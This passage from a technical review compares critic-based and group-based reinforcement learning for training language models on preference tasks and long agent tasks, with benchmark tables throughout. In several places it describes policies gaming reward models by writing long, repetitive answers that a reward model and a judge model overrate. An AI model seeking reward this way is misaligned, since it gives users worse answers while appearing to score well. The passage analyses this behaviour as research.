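| Huang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard (%) | 19.4 | 21.8 | – |
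| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | Arena-Hard (%) | 36.3 | 34.1 | – |
| Li, Fu and Guo | Qwen2.5 7B | Arena-Hard (%) | 52.9 | 51.5 | 50.8 |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Assistant replies, reward | 0.87 | 2.01 | 1.53 |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Summaries, reward | 2.81 | 2.34 | 3.18 |

The three Arena-Hard scores from Li, Fu and Guo each have a 95% confidence interval of about two points either way, so they don't show which method is best. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, RLOO beat PPO on all three tasks with both models they trained. GRPO beat PPO on assistant replies and image prompts but lost to PPO on summaries. The lack of a critic can't explain that loss, since RLOO has no critic either and did best of the three on summaries. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be the cause, but GRPO beat RLOO on assistant replies, so the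 division doesn't always hurt.

Choi and colleagues reported the best of three runs for each method. PPO trained on one answer per prompt while the group methods used several, so the group methods may have learned from more data. The comparison between two other methods, DRO and OREO, avoids this problem because both train a value network on single answers. DRO's network treats the whole answer as one action, while OREO's makes predictions token by token. DRO scored higher on all three tasks with both models. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting values accurately at every token, a weakness that critics also showed in mathematics.

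### The same algorithm with different rewards

The last stage of R1's training, which used GRPO with preference rewards, shows that GRPO can work on subjective goals in a leading model. It doesn't show what a critic would have added, or how much of the result depended on the reward.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, kept GRPO fixed and varied the reward. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to answer open-ended questions and follow writing instructions, with four answers per prompt. The first reward was ROUGE-L, an older measure of how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. The second was a general reward model with 3 billion parameters. The third was PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model they built for the purpose and trained on 19,000 rated examples to predict an answer's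 quality rating, given a reference answer.

GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. The table covers the 3-billion-parameter policies.

| Training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Rated 4 or 5 by people | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 37.8% | 194 |
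| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 41.7% | 182 |
| GRPO with the general reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 31.7% | 710 |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51.0% | 258 |

With the general reward model, GRPO made the policy worse in the eyes of human readers. The reward rose with length, and within 60 training steps the policy was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 rated these answers as highly as PrefBERT's, which is a warning about every comparison that relies on a judge model alone. (PrefBERT's overall human scores are lower than its scores on each of the three datasets that make up the test, which is arithmetically impossible for an average, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.)

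PrefBERT had access to a reference answer, an advantage the general reward model lacked. Many subjective tasks have no reference answers, and collecting them can be expensive. Still, the experiment shows that the same group comparison can improve or damage a policy's writing, depending on the reward. Adding a critic would not have removed the incentive to write long answers.

### Using the group's scores differently

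Some researchers accept that group comparison handles noisy scores badly and change what it does with them. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so only the order of their scores deserves trust. Their method, GPRS, replaces each score with the share of the group that it equals or beats:

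$$B_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}(R_i \geq R_j).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. GPRS then subtracts the group's average $B$ without dividing by the standard deviation.

For the scores 0.71, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.71, the values of $B$ are 0.75, 1, 0.25 and 0.75, and the advantages are +0.06, +0.31, −0.44 and +0.06. The widely spread group with a top score of 0.95 gets the same advantages, so GPRS doesn't fix the near-tie problem. It does reduce the effect of extreme scores, so a reward model that wildly overrates one answer does less damage. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 20, the last score pulls the mean up to 6.5, and GRPO gives the second-best answer an advantage of −0.45. GPRS gives it +0.125, and would give the top answer the same advantage if it scored 4 instead of 20.

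Zhu, Xu and colleagues tested GPRS on summaries and assistant replies with two policies, using GPT-4o-mini to compare each policy's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. GPRS had an average win rate of 63.0% on summaries and 65.0% on assistant replies, compared with 55.0% and 55.6% for GRPO. GRPO's results also varied a lot across reward models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, while GPRS's were steadier. Policies trained with GRPO achieved higher rewards partly by writing long answers with repetitive or uninformative content.

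On mathematics, where the reward took only two values, GPRS and GRPO scored nearly the same, at 47.4% and 47.0%. That fits the idea that GPRS helps by discarding unreliable differences in the size of scores. But the study didn't include Dr. GRPO, so some of the gain on preferences may come from leaving out the division. The study didn't include a critic either.

Li, Fu and Guo take the opposite approach and use more of the reward model's information. Before a reward model puts out its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers. Their method, GraphAE, compares these lists and pulls the scores of similar answers together. It chooses adjusted scores $\tilde{R}_i$ that minimize

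$$\sum_i (\tilde{R}_i - R_i)^2 + \eta \sum_{i<j} K_{ij}\,(\tilde{R}_i - \tilde{R}_j)^2.$$

The first sum keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second penalizes differences between the scores of answers $i$ and $j$ in proportion to the answers' similarity $K_{ij}$, which lies between 0 and 1. This assumes that a large gap between two almost identical answers is probably noise. The parameter $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With only two answers, the adjustment divides the gap between their scores by $1 + 2\eta K_{12}$. At $\eta = 1$, a gap of 1.0 falls to 0.36 if the similarity is 0.9, but only to 0.83 if it is 0.1.

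With GRPO on Qwen2.5 7B, GraphAE raised the Arena-Hard score from 51.5% to 57.8% and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 36.3% to 42.9%. On Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose by only 2.7 points. Assigning the representations to the wrong answers made the results worse than with plain GRPO, so the gain depends on what the representations contain.

A control experiment by Li, Fu and Guo suggests how much scores vary by chance. They moved every score in a group towards the mean by the same fraction. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, as in their formula, the advantages don't change, because the gaps and the standard deviation shrink together. Yet the adjusted AlpacaEval scores of these runs ranged from 34.5% to 36.4%. Differences of two points between methods, including those between PPO and GRPO, may therefore be due to chance. GraphAE's gain on Qwen is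 much larger than this variation, but its gain on Llama is less certain.

GraphAE helped most where plain GRPO had produced groups with widely spread scores. The average reward rose by 10.4 in those groups and fell slightly in groups with a small spread. Li, Fu and Guo conclude that the method works best when scores are noisy. The pattern could partly be a selection effect, because a group with a wide spread often contains at least one very bad answer, and a new set of answers to the same prompt would probably do better under any method. Either way, the result does not support the idea that near-ties are the main problem.

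### Critics trained on rubric scores and noisy rewards

Rubric scores have been a natural test for group methods since *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, which Qi and colleagues cite for the approach. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended prompts, each with its own rubric, and a separate 4-billion-parameter model judged the answers. Their group method was Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, with 16 answers per prompt. The critic-based runs used one answer per prompt and the same total number of answers. One used an established training recipe, another used BPCO, their improved recipe, and a third also let the critic read the rubric.

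Both BPCO versions learned faster than Dr. GRPO, which has no critic, but Dr. GRPO eventually reached comparable scores. The run that trained its critic with the older recipe finished slightly below the others. On this task, a well-trained critic saved training steps but did not improve the final result, and a badly trained critic led to slightly lower scores than using no critic.

The critic-based runs may have learned faster because they used more prompts, rather than because the critic judged parts of an answer more precisely. With the same number of answers, they covered 16 times as many prompts in each step, and more varied prompts reduce the noise in an update. The comparison also leaves out the memory and computation the critic needs, so fewer steps don't necessarily mean that a run uses fewer resources.

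Giving the critic the rubric made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the policy. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple for the rubric to matter. Another possible explanation is that the critic served mainly as a baseline and was already good enough, so improving it removed little of the remaining noise. The comparison used reward, not human ratings.

*VRPO* makes the stronger claim that a critic can filter errors out of the reward. It changes the critic in two ways. First, it adds an information bottleneck, which compresses the text into a representation with random noise added, and training penalizes the critic for keeping information that doesn't help predict the reward. Second, the critic also has to predict the words of the answer through the fixed output layer of a language model, with extra training on the words that are hardest for it to predict.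 This is meant to keep the critic focused on the meaning of the text when the reward is misleading. On four mathematics datasets with noisy labels, average accuracy was 38.5% with the bottleneck alone and 42.4% with both changes.

In the experiment with majority-vote labels, VRPO reached 25.1% on the weaker model, compared with 23.7% for Dr. GRPO. The two methods have the same average on six of the seven tests, so the lead comes entirely from AIME 2024, where VRPO's advantage equals three of the 30 problems. On the stronger model, VRPO led by 1.6 points and scored higher on all seven tests, which is better evidence that the special critic helped.

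The dialogue experiment, in which PPO and GRPO both collapsed, used customer conversations about services such as insurance and food orders. Both methods' replies grew much longer during training, while VRPO's stayed about the same length. PPO's ordinary critic thus gave no protection against a reward model that scored longer replies higher. VRPO raised the average score from 85.9% to a peak of 88.1% but ended at 83.8%, below the starting model. Its special critic prevented a collapse, but developers would still have had to stop training near the peak to keep the gain. The main dialogue comparison omits Dr. GRPO, which had done much better than GRPO on the noisy mathematics labels.

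### A value model in place of the reward model

Huang and colleagues go further and drop the reward model. In ordinary preference training, the critic learns only from the reward model's scores, with no new human or AI judgements. Huang and colleagues argue that the critic therefore learns only what was already in the preference data, and that developers could train a value model on those data directly. Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), trains one "global value model" in advance and freezes it.

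The global value model reads a partial answer and estimates, for each token, how good the finished answer will be. Since this depends on who finishes it, the model also reads a sample of the policy's answers to other questions. During reinforcement learning, its output serves directly as the advantage:

$$\hat{A}_t = Q(\tau, s_t, a_t).$$

Here $\tau$ is the sample of the policy's other answers, and $Q$ is the estimated value of choosing token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. The update uses no separate reward.

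This makes the global value model very different from a critic that serves as a baseline. It contains the preferences, and the policy learns to produce whatever the model overrates. In the terms used for other methods, it is a reward model that scores throughout an answer. DVPO's results are therefore evidence for this kind of scoring, not for adding a critic to an existing reward model.

DVPO scored higher than PPO and GRPO in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, it reached 39.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 36.3% for PPO and 34.1% for GRPO. Many of the other margins were small. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, for example, DVPO scored 11.8% and PPO scored 11.7%.

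The savings depend on the comparison. The table shows memory per GPU and time per training step on eight A100 GPUs.

| Method | Memory, 8B model | Time, 8B model | Memory, 3B model | Time, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79.0 GB | 70.2 s | 41.4 GB | 23.0 s |
| GRPO | 64.4 GB | 57.9 s | 28.2 GB | 22.2 s |
| DVPO | 60.5 GB | 48.0 s | 27.5 GB | 13.0 s |

DVPO uses 23% to 34% less memory than PPO, mainly because it doesn't train a second model alongside the policy. It uses only 2% to 6% less memory than GRPO, but takes 17% to 41% less time because it needs one answer per prompt, while GRPO generated five.

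Huang and colleagues also tested how often the global value model and PPO's critic identified the better of two answers. On one set of preference data, the global value model was right 68.1% of the time and the critic 60.6%. This test favors the global value model because it learned from answers by many different models, whereas a critic only has to predict the current policy's scores. Compared with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, the global value model did better on hard chat questions (67.5% vs. 58.5%) and worse on easy ones (88.3% vs. 95.5%).

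The proof that the two training routes are equivalent assumes that the frozen model's estimates stay close to the true values for the policy in training. This is a strong assumption, because those values change as the policy improves, and keeping up with them is the hard part of training a critic. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail when conditions change a lot, that the preference data must cover the relevant answers, and that a frozen model can't make full use of new feedback. DVPO is therefore a poor fit for live users, whose changing preferences are one of the better reasons to train a critic.

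A smaller weakness is that the advantage formula subtracts no baseline. In one example from the paper, the question asks whether Beijing, "as an island", is in Asia, and the correct answer begins by saying that Beijing is not an island. The model gives the word "not" a positive value of 0.21, but it gives five of the seven tokens shown negative values. Used directly as advantages, these values would make most of a correct answer less likely in that update. A constant offset cancels on average, but it adds noise that a baseline would remove.

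### What makes the most difference

These studies use different models and measures, so their effects can't be compared directly, but the order of their sizes is fairly clear. With GRPO unchanged, replacing a general reward model with PrefBERT raised the share of answers that people rated 4 or 5 from 32% to 51%. Changes in how a group method handles noisy scores often added five to ten points. Switching between PPO and GRPO usually changed chat benchmark scores by less than three points, in either direction.

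A developer whose policy gets worse at a subjective task should therefore check the reward first, by having people read the highest-scoring answers. If the reward is sound but noisy, it is worth trying to drop the division by the standard deviation before adding a second network, though the advantages may then need rescaling across the batch. A critic becomes more attractive when each prompt gets only one answer or when preferences shift during training, as in the simulated changes of writing style. It is unclear how much a critic would help on ordinary preference tasks, because none of these studies used human ratings to compare a well-trained critic with a group method that omits the division.

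## Long tasks with many steps and tool calls

An agent that fixes a bug may open twenty files, run the test suite several times and undo half its changes before it gets a score, which is usually a single 0 or 1. The theoretical case for a critic is strongest on tasks like this, because noise in the update can grow with the number of actions and each additional attempt for a group can take many minutes. In recent comparisons on agent tasks, critic-based methods have usually beaten GRPO, but most margins were below five percentage points, and the winning method typically differed from GRPO in other ways besides the critic.

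### Why groups work less well for agents

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent diagnoses a bug correctly and then breaks an unrelated test with a careless edit, GRPO penalizes the diagnosis as well as the edit. Such errors average out over enough attempts, but an attempt with 100 tool calls mixes many more good and bad actions than a short answer does, and collecting enough attempts takes much longer.

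*Learning Without Critics?*, the 2025 study of classical control problems, found that methods without a critic did worse than PPO except on short tasks such as CartPole, in which the policy balances a pole on a cart. Language-model agents differ from these experiments in ways that favor group-based methods such as GRPO. The control policies were small networks that started with no knowledge, whereas a pre-trained language model can often solve some of the tasks before reinforcement learning begins. The study also grouped unrelated episodes, while GRPO for language models compares attempts at the same prompt. The results give a reason to expect methods without a critic to struggle on long tasks, but they can't show how long a task must be before a language model needs one.

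Groups also make the training data older. Because attempts vary so much in length, many developers train asynchronously, with some GPUs generating attempts while others update the policy. GRPO can't use an attempt until the rest of its group has finished. If the trainer updates the policy every five minutes and the slowest of eight attempts finishes 40 minutes after the fastest, the fastest attempt's policy lag grows by eight versions while it waits. Even if only one attempt in ten is slow, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one slow attempt and are delayed.

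In *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with a 4-billion-parameter model that could run Python code. GRPO's data had the largest policy lag, while a critic-based method with one attempt per prompt trained on much fresher data. On eight GPUs, 500 training steps took 48.7 hours with GRPO and 35.5 hours with the single-attempt method, even though the single-attempt method also had to train a critic. Much of the gap came from how the GPUs were split between training and generation. Moving two GPUs from training to generation cut GRPO's time to 39.6 hours, 12% more than the single-attempt method took.

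The time saving comes from using single attempts, not from the critic. A record of past rewards for each prompt, such as SPO's, would also remove the wait if it gave a good enough baseline.

A long task can also produce more text than the model can read at once. Many agents then summarize their work and continue from the summary, which splits one attempt into several pieces. One attempt may have two pieces and another four, and the second piece of each starts from a different summary, so averaging the results of all the second pieces would compare agents in different situations. A developer can still average over whole attempts, because each one ends with a single score. But every piece of an attempt, including the summaries, then gets the same advantage, which is the same problem of equal credit as before.

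### How SAO trains on single attempts

Hou and colleagues designed SAO (Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization) for these conditions. SAO, the critic-based method from their single-answer experiments, replaces each group of attempts with a single attempt and a critic. It also changes how training handles outdated tokens and text from tools.

PPO's clipping doesn't limit a token that has become much more likely but has a negative advantage. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.02 when the agent generated it and has a probability of 0.20 now, so the ratio $\rho$ is 10. The attempt failed, and the token's advantage is −1. PPO takes the smaller of 10 × −1 and 1.2 × −1, which is −10, so this token counts ten times as much as one whose probability hasn't changed. SAO instead drops every token whose ratio lies outside a fixed range, regardless of the sign of its advantage. It multiplies each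 token's advantage by

$$f(\rho) = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if } 1-\epsilon_\ell < \rho < 1+\epsilon_h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The range was 0.7 to 6 in the mathematics runs and 0.2 to 4 in the coding runs, so SAO would discard the token in the example. These upper limits are much looser than PPO's usual limit of 1.2 for tokens with a positive advantage. But SAO's rule is strict in that it applies both limits to every token and removes outdated tokens completely.

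SAO also simplifies how training calculates the ratio. An asynchronous system may update the policy several times during one long attempt, so the attempt's tokens come from different versions. Storing all those versions to recompute the old probabilities would take too much memory. SAO instead records each token's probability when it is generated and compares it with the probability under the current policy.

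An agent's attempt alternates between the model's own tokens and text from tools, such as an error log. The model didn't choose the words in the log, so training shouldn't give them credit. SAO's version of GAE skips them. At the end of one action, the change in the critic's prediction is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s_{\text{next}}) - V(s_{\text{end}}),$$

where $V(s_{\text{end}})$ is the prediction at the last token of the action and $V(s_{\text{next}})$ is the prediction at the start of the next action, after the model has received the log. If the critic predicts 0.5 as the model finishes a command to run the tests, and 0.2 once the log shows failures, the change is −0.3. GAE then passes part of that change back to earlier tokens.

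Contrary to what Hou and colleagues say, the mathematical analysis by Bai and colleagues shows that skipping tool output does not filter out randomness in the tools' responses, because the critic's next prediction depends on what the tool returned. If the tests failed only because of a network fault, the command still gets the −0.3. The narrower benefit is that the critic's possibly erratic predictions in the middle of a log no longer affect the advantages, and a long log no longer adds thousands of tokens to the distance between an action and the final reward.

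Hou and colleagues also tried treating each turn as one action, so that all its tokens had the same advantage. After 400 training steps, two versions of this method scored 85.8% and 87.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8% when each token had a separate advantage. This suggests that the critic's predictions within a turn contain useful information, although the turn-based versions also calculated $\lambda$ differently.

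### How much of SAO's gain comes from the critic

The two methods without the new clipping rule both collapsed during training, plain GRPO after about 160 steps and the critic-based VAPO after about 90. GRPO's score therefore comes from before its collapse, and VAPO's presumably does too. The table gives accuracy in percent for mathematics with Python.

| Source of the advantage | Clipping | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
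|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| Groups of eight (GRPO) | Ordinary | 84.2 | 54.8 |
| Groups of eight (GRPO) | SAO's | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| Critic (VAPO) | Ordinary | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Critic (SAO) | SAO's | 97.3 | 74.8 |

Adding the new clipping rule to plain GRPO raises the AIME 2025 score by 9.3 points, and then replacing groups with SAO's critic adds another 3.8. In this order, clipping accounts for most of the gain. But VAPO, which uses a critic without the new clipping, scored 7.1 points above plain GRPO, so if the critic were added first, it would account for slightly more than half of the gain. VAPO also trains its critic differently from SAO, so these scores don't establish exactly how much each change contributes. The clipping rule's clearest effect is that it kept both group-based and critic-based training from collapsing.

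In the fairest comparison, where both methods use the same clipping, SAO scores 3.8 to 4.3 points higher than GRPO on each of the four mathematics tests that Hou and colleagues used. The two methods performed about equally well at first, and a clear gap opened only after about 400 training steps, so a short trial run could have ended before it appeared.

The paper's main results table lists one more SAO run, which scored 94.2% on AIME 2025. The run is labeled as using only the new clipping, but the paper doesn't explain what it left out. If it left out SAO's improvements to critic training but still used a critic, then that more ordinary critic beat groups by only 0.7 points, and the improvements supplied the rest of the lead. The table also appears to contain a copying error, because the fine-tuned model without Python has the same scores on two tests, 14.6% and 17.3%, as the original model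 with Python. The error doesn't affect the comparison between SAO and GRPO.

The coding experiment involved much longer interactions, with up to 300 turns per task in the evaluation. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. The starting model solved 23.0% of them. Training raised this to 27.0% with GRPO using SAO's clipping, and to 29.8% with SAO. The 2.8-point difference between the two methods equals 14 tasks, few enough that chance could explain it. Hou and colleagues don't give a coding score for plain GRPO, so it is unclear whether clipping contributed as much in coding as in mathematics.

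### Credit across context summaries

A summary can decide whether an agent succeeds, because the agent loses most of the information that the summary leaves out. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had three different models write summaries for the same agent on software tasks. The agent solved between 49.0% and 55.5% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the summaries. CompactionRL therefore treats writing a summary as an action and trains it with the task's final reward.

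When fewer than 10,240 tokens of space remain, the agent writes a summary and continues from it, with its last two turns kept word for word. A critic estimates advantages for all the tokens the model writes, including those in the summaries. Training processes each piece of the attempt separately and places the final reward at the end of every piece. Without a correction, an action in the first piece would seem to come shortly before the outcome even if the agent wrote another 10,000 tokens afterwards. CompactionRL therefore multiplies every advantage in piece $s$ by

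$$(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}},$$

where $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in later pieces. With $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.9999$ and 10,000 later tokens, the factor is 0.37.

Li and colleagues describe this as an approximation to GAE over the whole attempt. The approximation gives the final reward the right weight but also reduces credit for events within the early piece. Suppose the agent finds the cause of a bug in the first piece and the critic's prediction immediately rises by 0.3. GAE over the whole attempt would count that rise in full for the token that caused it, while the approximation counts only 0.11.

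The main group-based comparison is SUPO, a 2025 method that also trains an agent to write summaries. SUPO compares whole attempts and assigns each attempt's group-relative advantage to every piece of that attempt. Li and colleagues trained the same 106-billion-parameter model, GLM-4.5-Air, with their own implementation of SUPO and with CompactionRL. They tested the trained models on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents that work through a command line. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with summaries allowed in every case.

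| Training | SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| SUPO | 61.8 | 21.3 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 |
| CompactionRL without equal weight per token | 60.0 | 21.3 |
| CompactionRL without the correction across pieces | 63.0 | 22.5 |

CompactionRL beat SUPO by 4.6 and 4.9 points, but the critic wasn't the only difference. CompactionRL also used one attempt per prompt instead of a group, and it weighted every token equally in the update. If it had weighted every piece equally, an attempt the agent split into many pieces would have counted more than an unsplit one, and a short summary would have counted as much as a long stretch of work. Without the token weighting, CompactionRL's score fell to 60.0%, below SUPO's. Li and colleagues don't say how their SUPO run weighted tokens, so part of the 4.6-point gap may come from the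 weighting.

Each run used 1,405 prompts and between 11,000 and 11,500 attempts. Like SUPO, CompactionRL therefore attempted each task about eight times on average, but it didn't need to compare those attempts with one another. Even with critic training included, CompactionRL took 1,472 GPU-hours, 8% fewer than SUPO's 1,600.

Developers can also avoid splitting attempts by raising the model's token limit. Li and colleagues trained the same model without summaries, using a limit of 160,000 tokens instead of 80,000. When tested with the longer limit, it solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and 22.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, so CompactionRL did better with half the limit. But this comparison shows the benefit of learning to summarize rather than of using a critic.

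### The same mathematics problems with and without tools

Bai and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether tasks with several steps favor a critic. They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on the same mathematics problems in two versions: a single-turn version, in which the model wrote its solution as text, and a multi-turn version, in which it could run Python code over up to 16 turns. The two versions started from different checkpoints because tool use required some training beforehand.

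SAO relies on value pretraining, which means training the critic on a large amount of data before the policy starts to learn. Neither the pretrained critic nor the process for producing it is public, so Bai and colleagues built LiSAO, a simpler version whose critic starts as a copy of the policy and trains for only ten steps before the policy begins to change. They also built Li2SAO, which starts with group comparison and switches to the critic later. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME.

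| Method | Single-turn, step 100 | Single-turn, step 500 | With Python, step 100 | With Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| LiSAO | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Li2SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

On single-turn mathematics, GRPO led LiSAO by 9.9 points at step 100 and by 1.7 points at step 500. With Python, LiSAO was 6.0 points behind at step 100 but finished 1.4 points ahead. LiSAO led on all three editions of the competition, by 0.7 to 2.3 points.

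The clipping rule could explain LiSAO's final 1.4-point lead over GRPO. LiSAO used SAO's clipping while GRPO used ordinary clipping, and switching GRPO to SAO's clipping had added 9.3 points in experiments by Hou and colleagues. However, LiSAO had the same advantage on single-turn mathematics and still finished behind GRPO. The reversal between the two kinds of task is therefore better evidence for the critic than the 1.4-point lead alone.

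Li2SAO's early results also suggest that clipping mattered. At step 100, it hadn't yet switched to the critic, and its policy was still learning from groups of eight, as GRPO's was. The main difference between the two methods was SAO's clipping rule. Li2SAO was already 7.4 points ahead on single-turn mathematics, but only 0.8 points ahead with Python. A GRPO run with SAO's clipping would show how much of Li2SAO's final lead over GRPO, 3.4 points without tools and 2.8 with them, could be due to the critic.

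### Why LiSAO started slowly

Bai and colleagues attribute LiSAO's slow start to its untrained critic. They measured the critic's explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 if the critic does no better than predicting a constant, and negative if it does worse. When the policy started learning at step 10, explained variance was about −3 on single-turn mathematics and −5 with Python. Because $\lambda$ was below 1, some of the critic's errors went directly into the advantages. Explained variance reached zero at about step 30 on single-turn mathematics and step 36 with Python. With Python, it rose from about 0.1 at step 50 to 0.4 at step 200, and LiSAO narrowed the gap with GRPO over the same period.

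This explanation fits tool use better than single-turn mathematics. In the single-turn runs, LiSAO kept up with GRPO on the training problems until about step 50 and then fell behind, even though the critic's explained variance was already positive. Bai and colleagues suggest that a single text solution with one final score gives a critic little to distinguish partway through, so a group average is already a good baseline. The critic may also still have been a worse baseline than the average of eight attempts, since its explained variance was just above zero.

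Li2SAO trains the critic before relying on it. In the first phase, the policy attempts each prompt eight times and learns from group-relative advantages. Meanwhile, the critic learns to predict each attempt's reward minus the group's average. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the targets are +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The critic therefore has to learn what distinguishes a successful attempt from a failed one at the same problem. It can't do well merely by recognizing easy prompts, which was the weakness that Kazemnejad and colleagues found in PPO's critic.

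Li2SAO switches once the critic meets two conditions for ten steps in a row. The critic must explain more than 20% of the variation in rewards within groups, and it must rate successful attempts above failed ones more than 65% of the time. Training then moves from 16 prompts with eight attempts each to 128 prompts with one attempt each, and the critic goes back to predicting the full reward. If the critic doesn't meet the conditions by step 150, Li2SAO switches anyway. In these runs, it switched at step 142 on single-turn mathematics and step 137 with Python.

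Starting with groups did not slow training. With Python, Li2SAO took 33.1 hours, compared with 35.5 for LiSAO, because Li2SAO used groups while answers were still short and single attempts once they became long. Developers without a pretrained critic can therefore use group comparison while a new critic is least reliable.

### Software tasks with larger models

Bai and colleagues then trained two 30-billion-parameter models to fix software bugs over up to 300 turns. They compared several group-based methods, including GSPO, which measures policy lag over a whole answer instead of token by token. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the full SWE-bench Verified set.

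| Method | Uses a critic | General model | Coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 21.6 | 49.2 |
| GRPO | No | 24.6 | 52.8 |
| DAPO | No | 24.2 | 53.0 |
| GSPO | No | 25.8 | 53.6 |
| LiSAO | Yes | 25.4 | 53.2 |
| Li2SAO | After the first phase | 27.2 | 54.2 |

Although these were the longest tasks in the study, GSPO scored 0.4 points higher than LiSAO on both models. LiSAO scored 0.8 and 0.4 points higher than GRPO, or four and two tasks out of 500. A critic without pretraining therefore did about as well as group comparison. Li2SAO scored highest on both models, ahead of GSPO by 1.4 and 0.6 points, or seven and three tasks.

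Much of Li2SAO's small advantage depended on how it trained the critic. When its critic learned the full reward from the start instead of the difference from the group average, the scores fell to 26.2% and 53.4%, the second slightly below GSPO's. These results suggest that a good critic is more useful on long tasks, but that an ordinary one may help little.

### Comparing individual steps without a critic

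Group methods can give different steps different amounts of credit. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng et al., 2025) introduces GiGPO, which finds situations that several attempts at a task have all reached. It treats the actions taken from each one as a second, smaller group.

GiGPO adds a step-level advantage to the usual advantage for the whole attempt, without a critic or additional attempts. It compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts. Suppose three of eight attempts to buy the same product in a simulated online shop reach the same page of search results. One then chooses the right product and earns a reward of 1, while the other two choose wrong products and earn 0. Subtracting the average reward of one third gives the successful choice an advantage of +0.67 and the other two −0.33 each. Feng and colleagues reported gains over GRPO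 of more than 12 percentage points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and more than 9 points on WebShop, a simulated shop. These gains are larger than those from critics in the software experiments, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

GiGPO works well when an environment has a limited number of situations that agents reach repeatedly. In software projects, two agents will usually have different files, test results and notes after a few edits, so GiGPO finds few steps to compare and becomes similar to GRPO. A critic can generalize between situations that are similar but not identical.

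SUPO doesn't help here, because it gives every piece of an attempt the same advantage. Another option is to save the agent's working environment and continue from that point several times, as VinePPO does with text. This would give direct estimates of a step's value, but each continuation of a long software task could take almost as long as a new attempt.

### What developers of large models have chosen

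The best-known switch to a critic for agent training came with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It is an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, explains that Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO, but the tasks for GLM-5.2 were so long that it divided attempts into pieces. The pieces were hard to average, so Z.ai moved to PPO with a critic. Hou et al. and Li et al. say that Z.ai used both SAO and CompactionRL to train GLM-5.2. Both lead authors did the work as interns at Z.ai.

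This shows that critic-based training is practical at a very large scale, but not how much the critic improved the model. Z.ai's announcement, *GLM-5.2* (2026), reports a score of 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 63.5 for GLM-5.1. But Z.ai also increased the model's context window to one million tokens and greatly expanded its training on long coding tasks. It hasn't published a version of GLM-5.2 trained with GRPO on the same tasks.

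GLM-5.1 is also evidence that group comparison can produce a capable agent. Z.ai's page for the model series, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, says that GLM-5.1 could keep improving its work over hundreds of rounds and thousands of tool calls. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* says that earlier GLM models learned with GRPO. If GLM-5.1 did too, it became good at long tasks without a critic.

Other Chinese developers have used group comparison for agents. DeepSeek's 2025 report on V3.2 describes using GRPO in a training stage that combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a method that takes several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. Both companies may have changed their methods since. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about how they train their leading models, so we can't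 tell from public information which approach is more common among the strongest agents.

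## How to train a critic that stays stable

ByteDance's VAPO scored 60% on AIME 2024 and ordinary PPO 5%, although both use a critic. Much of the difference comes from how they train it. Several research groups have since published recipes for critic training, which share most of their steps but differ widely in their settings.

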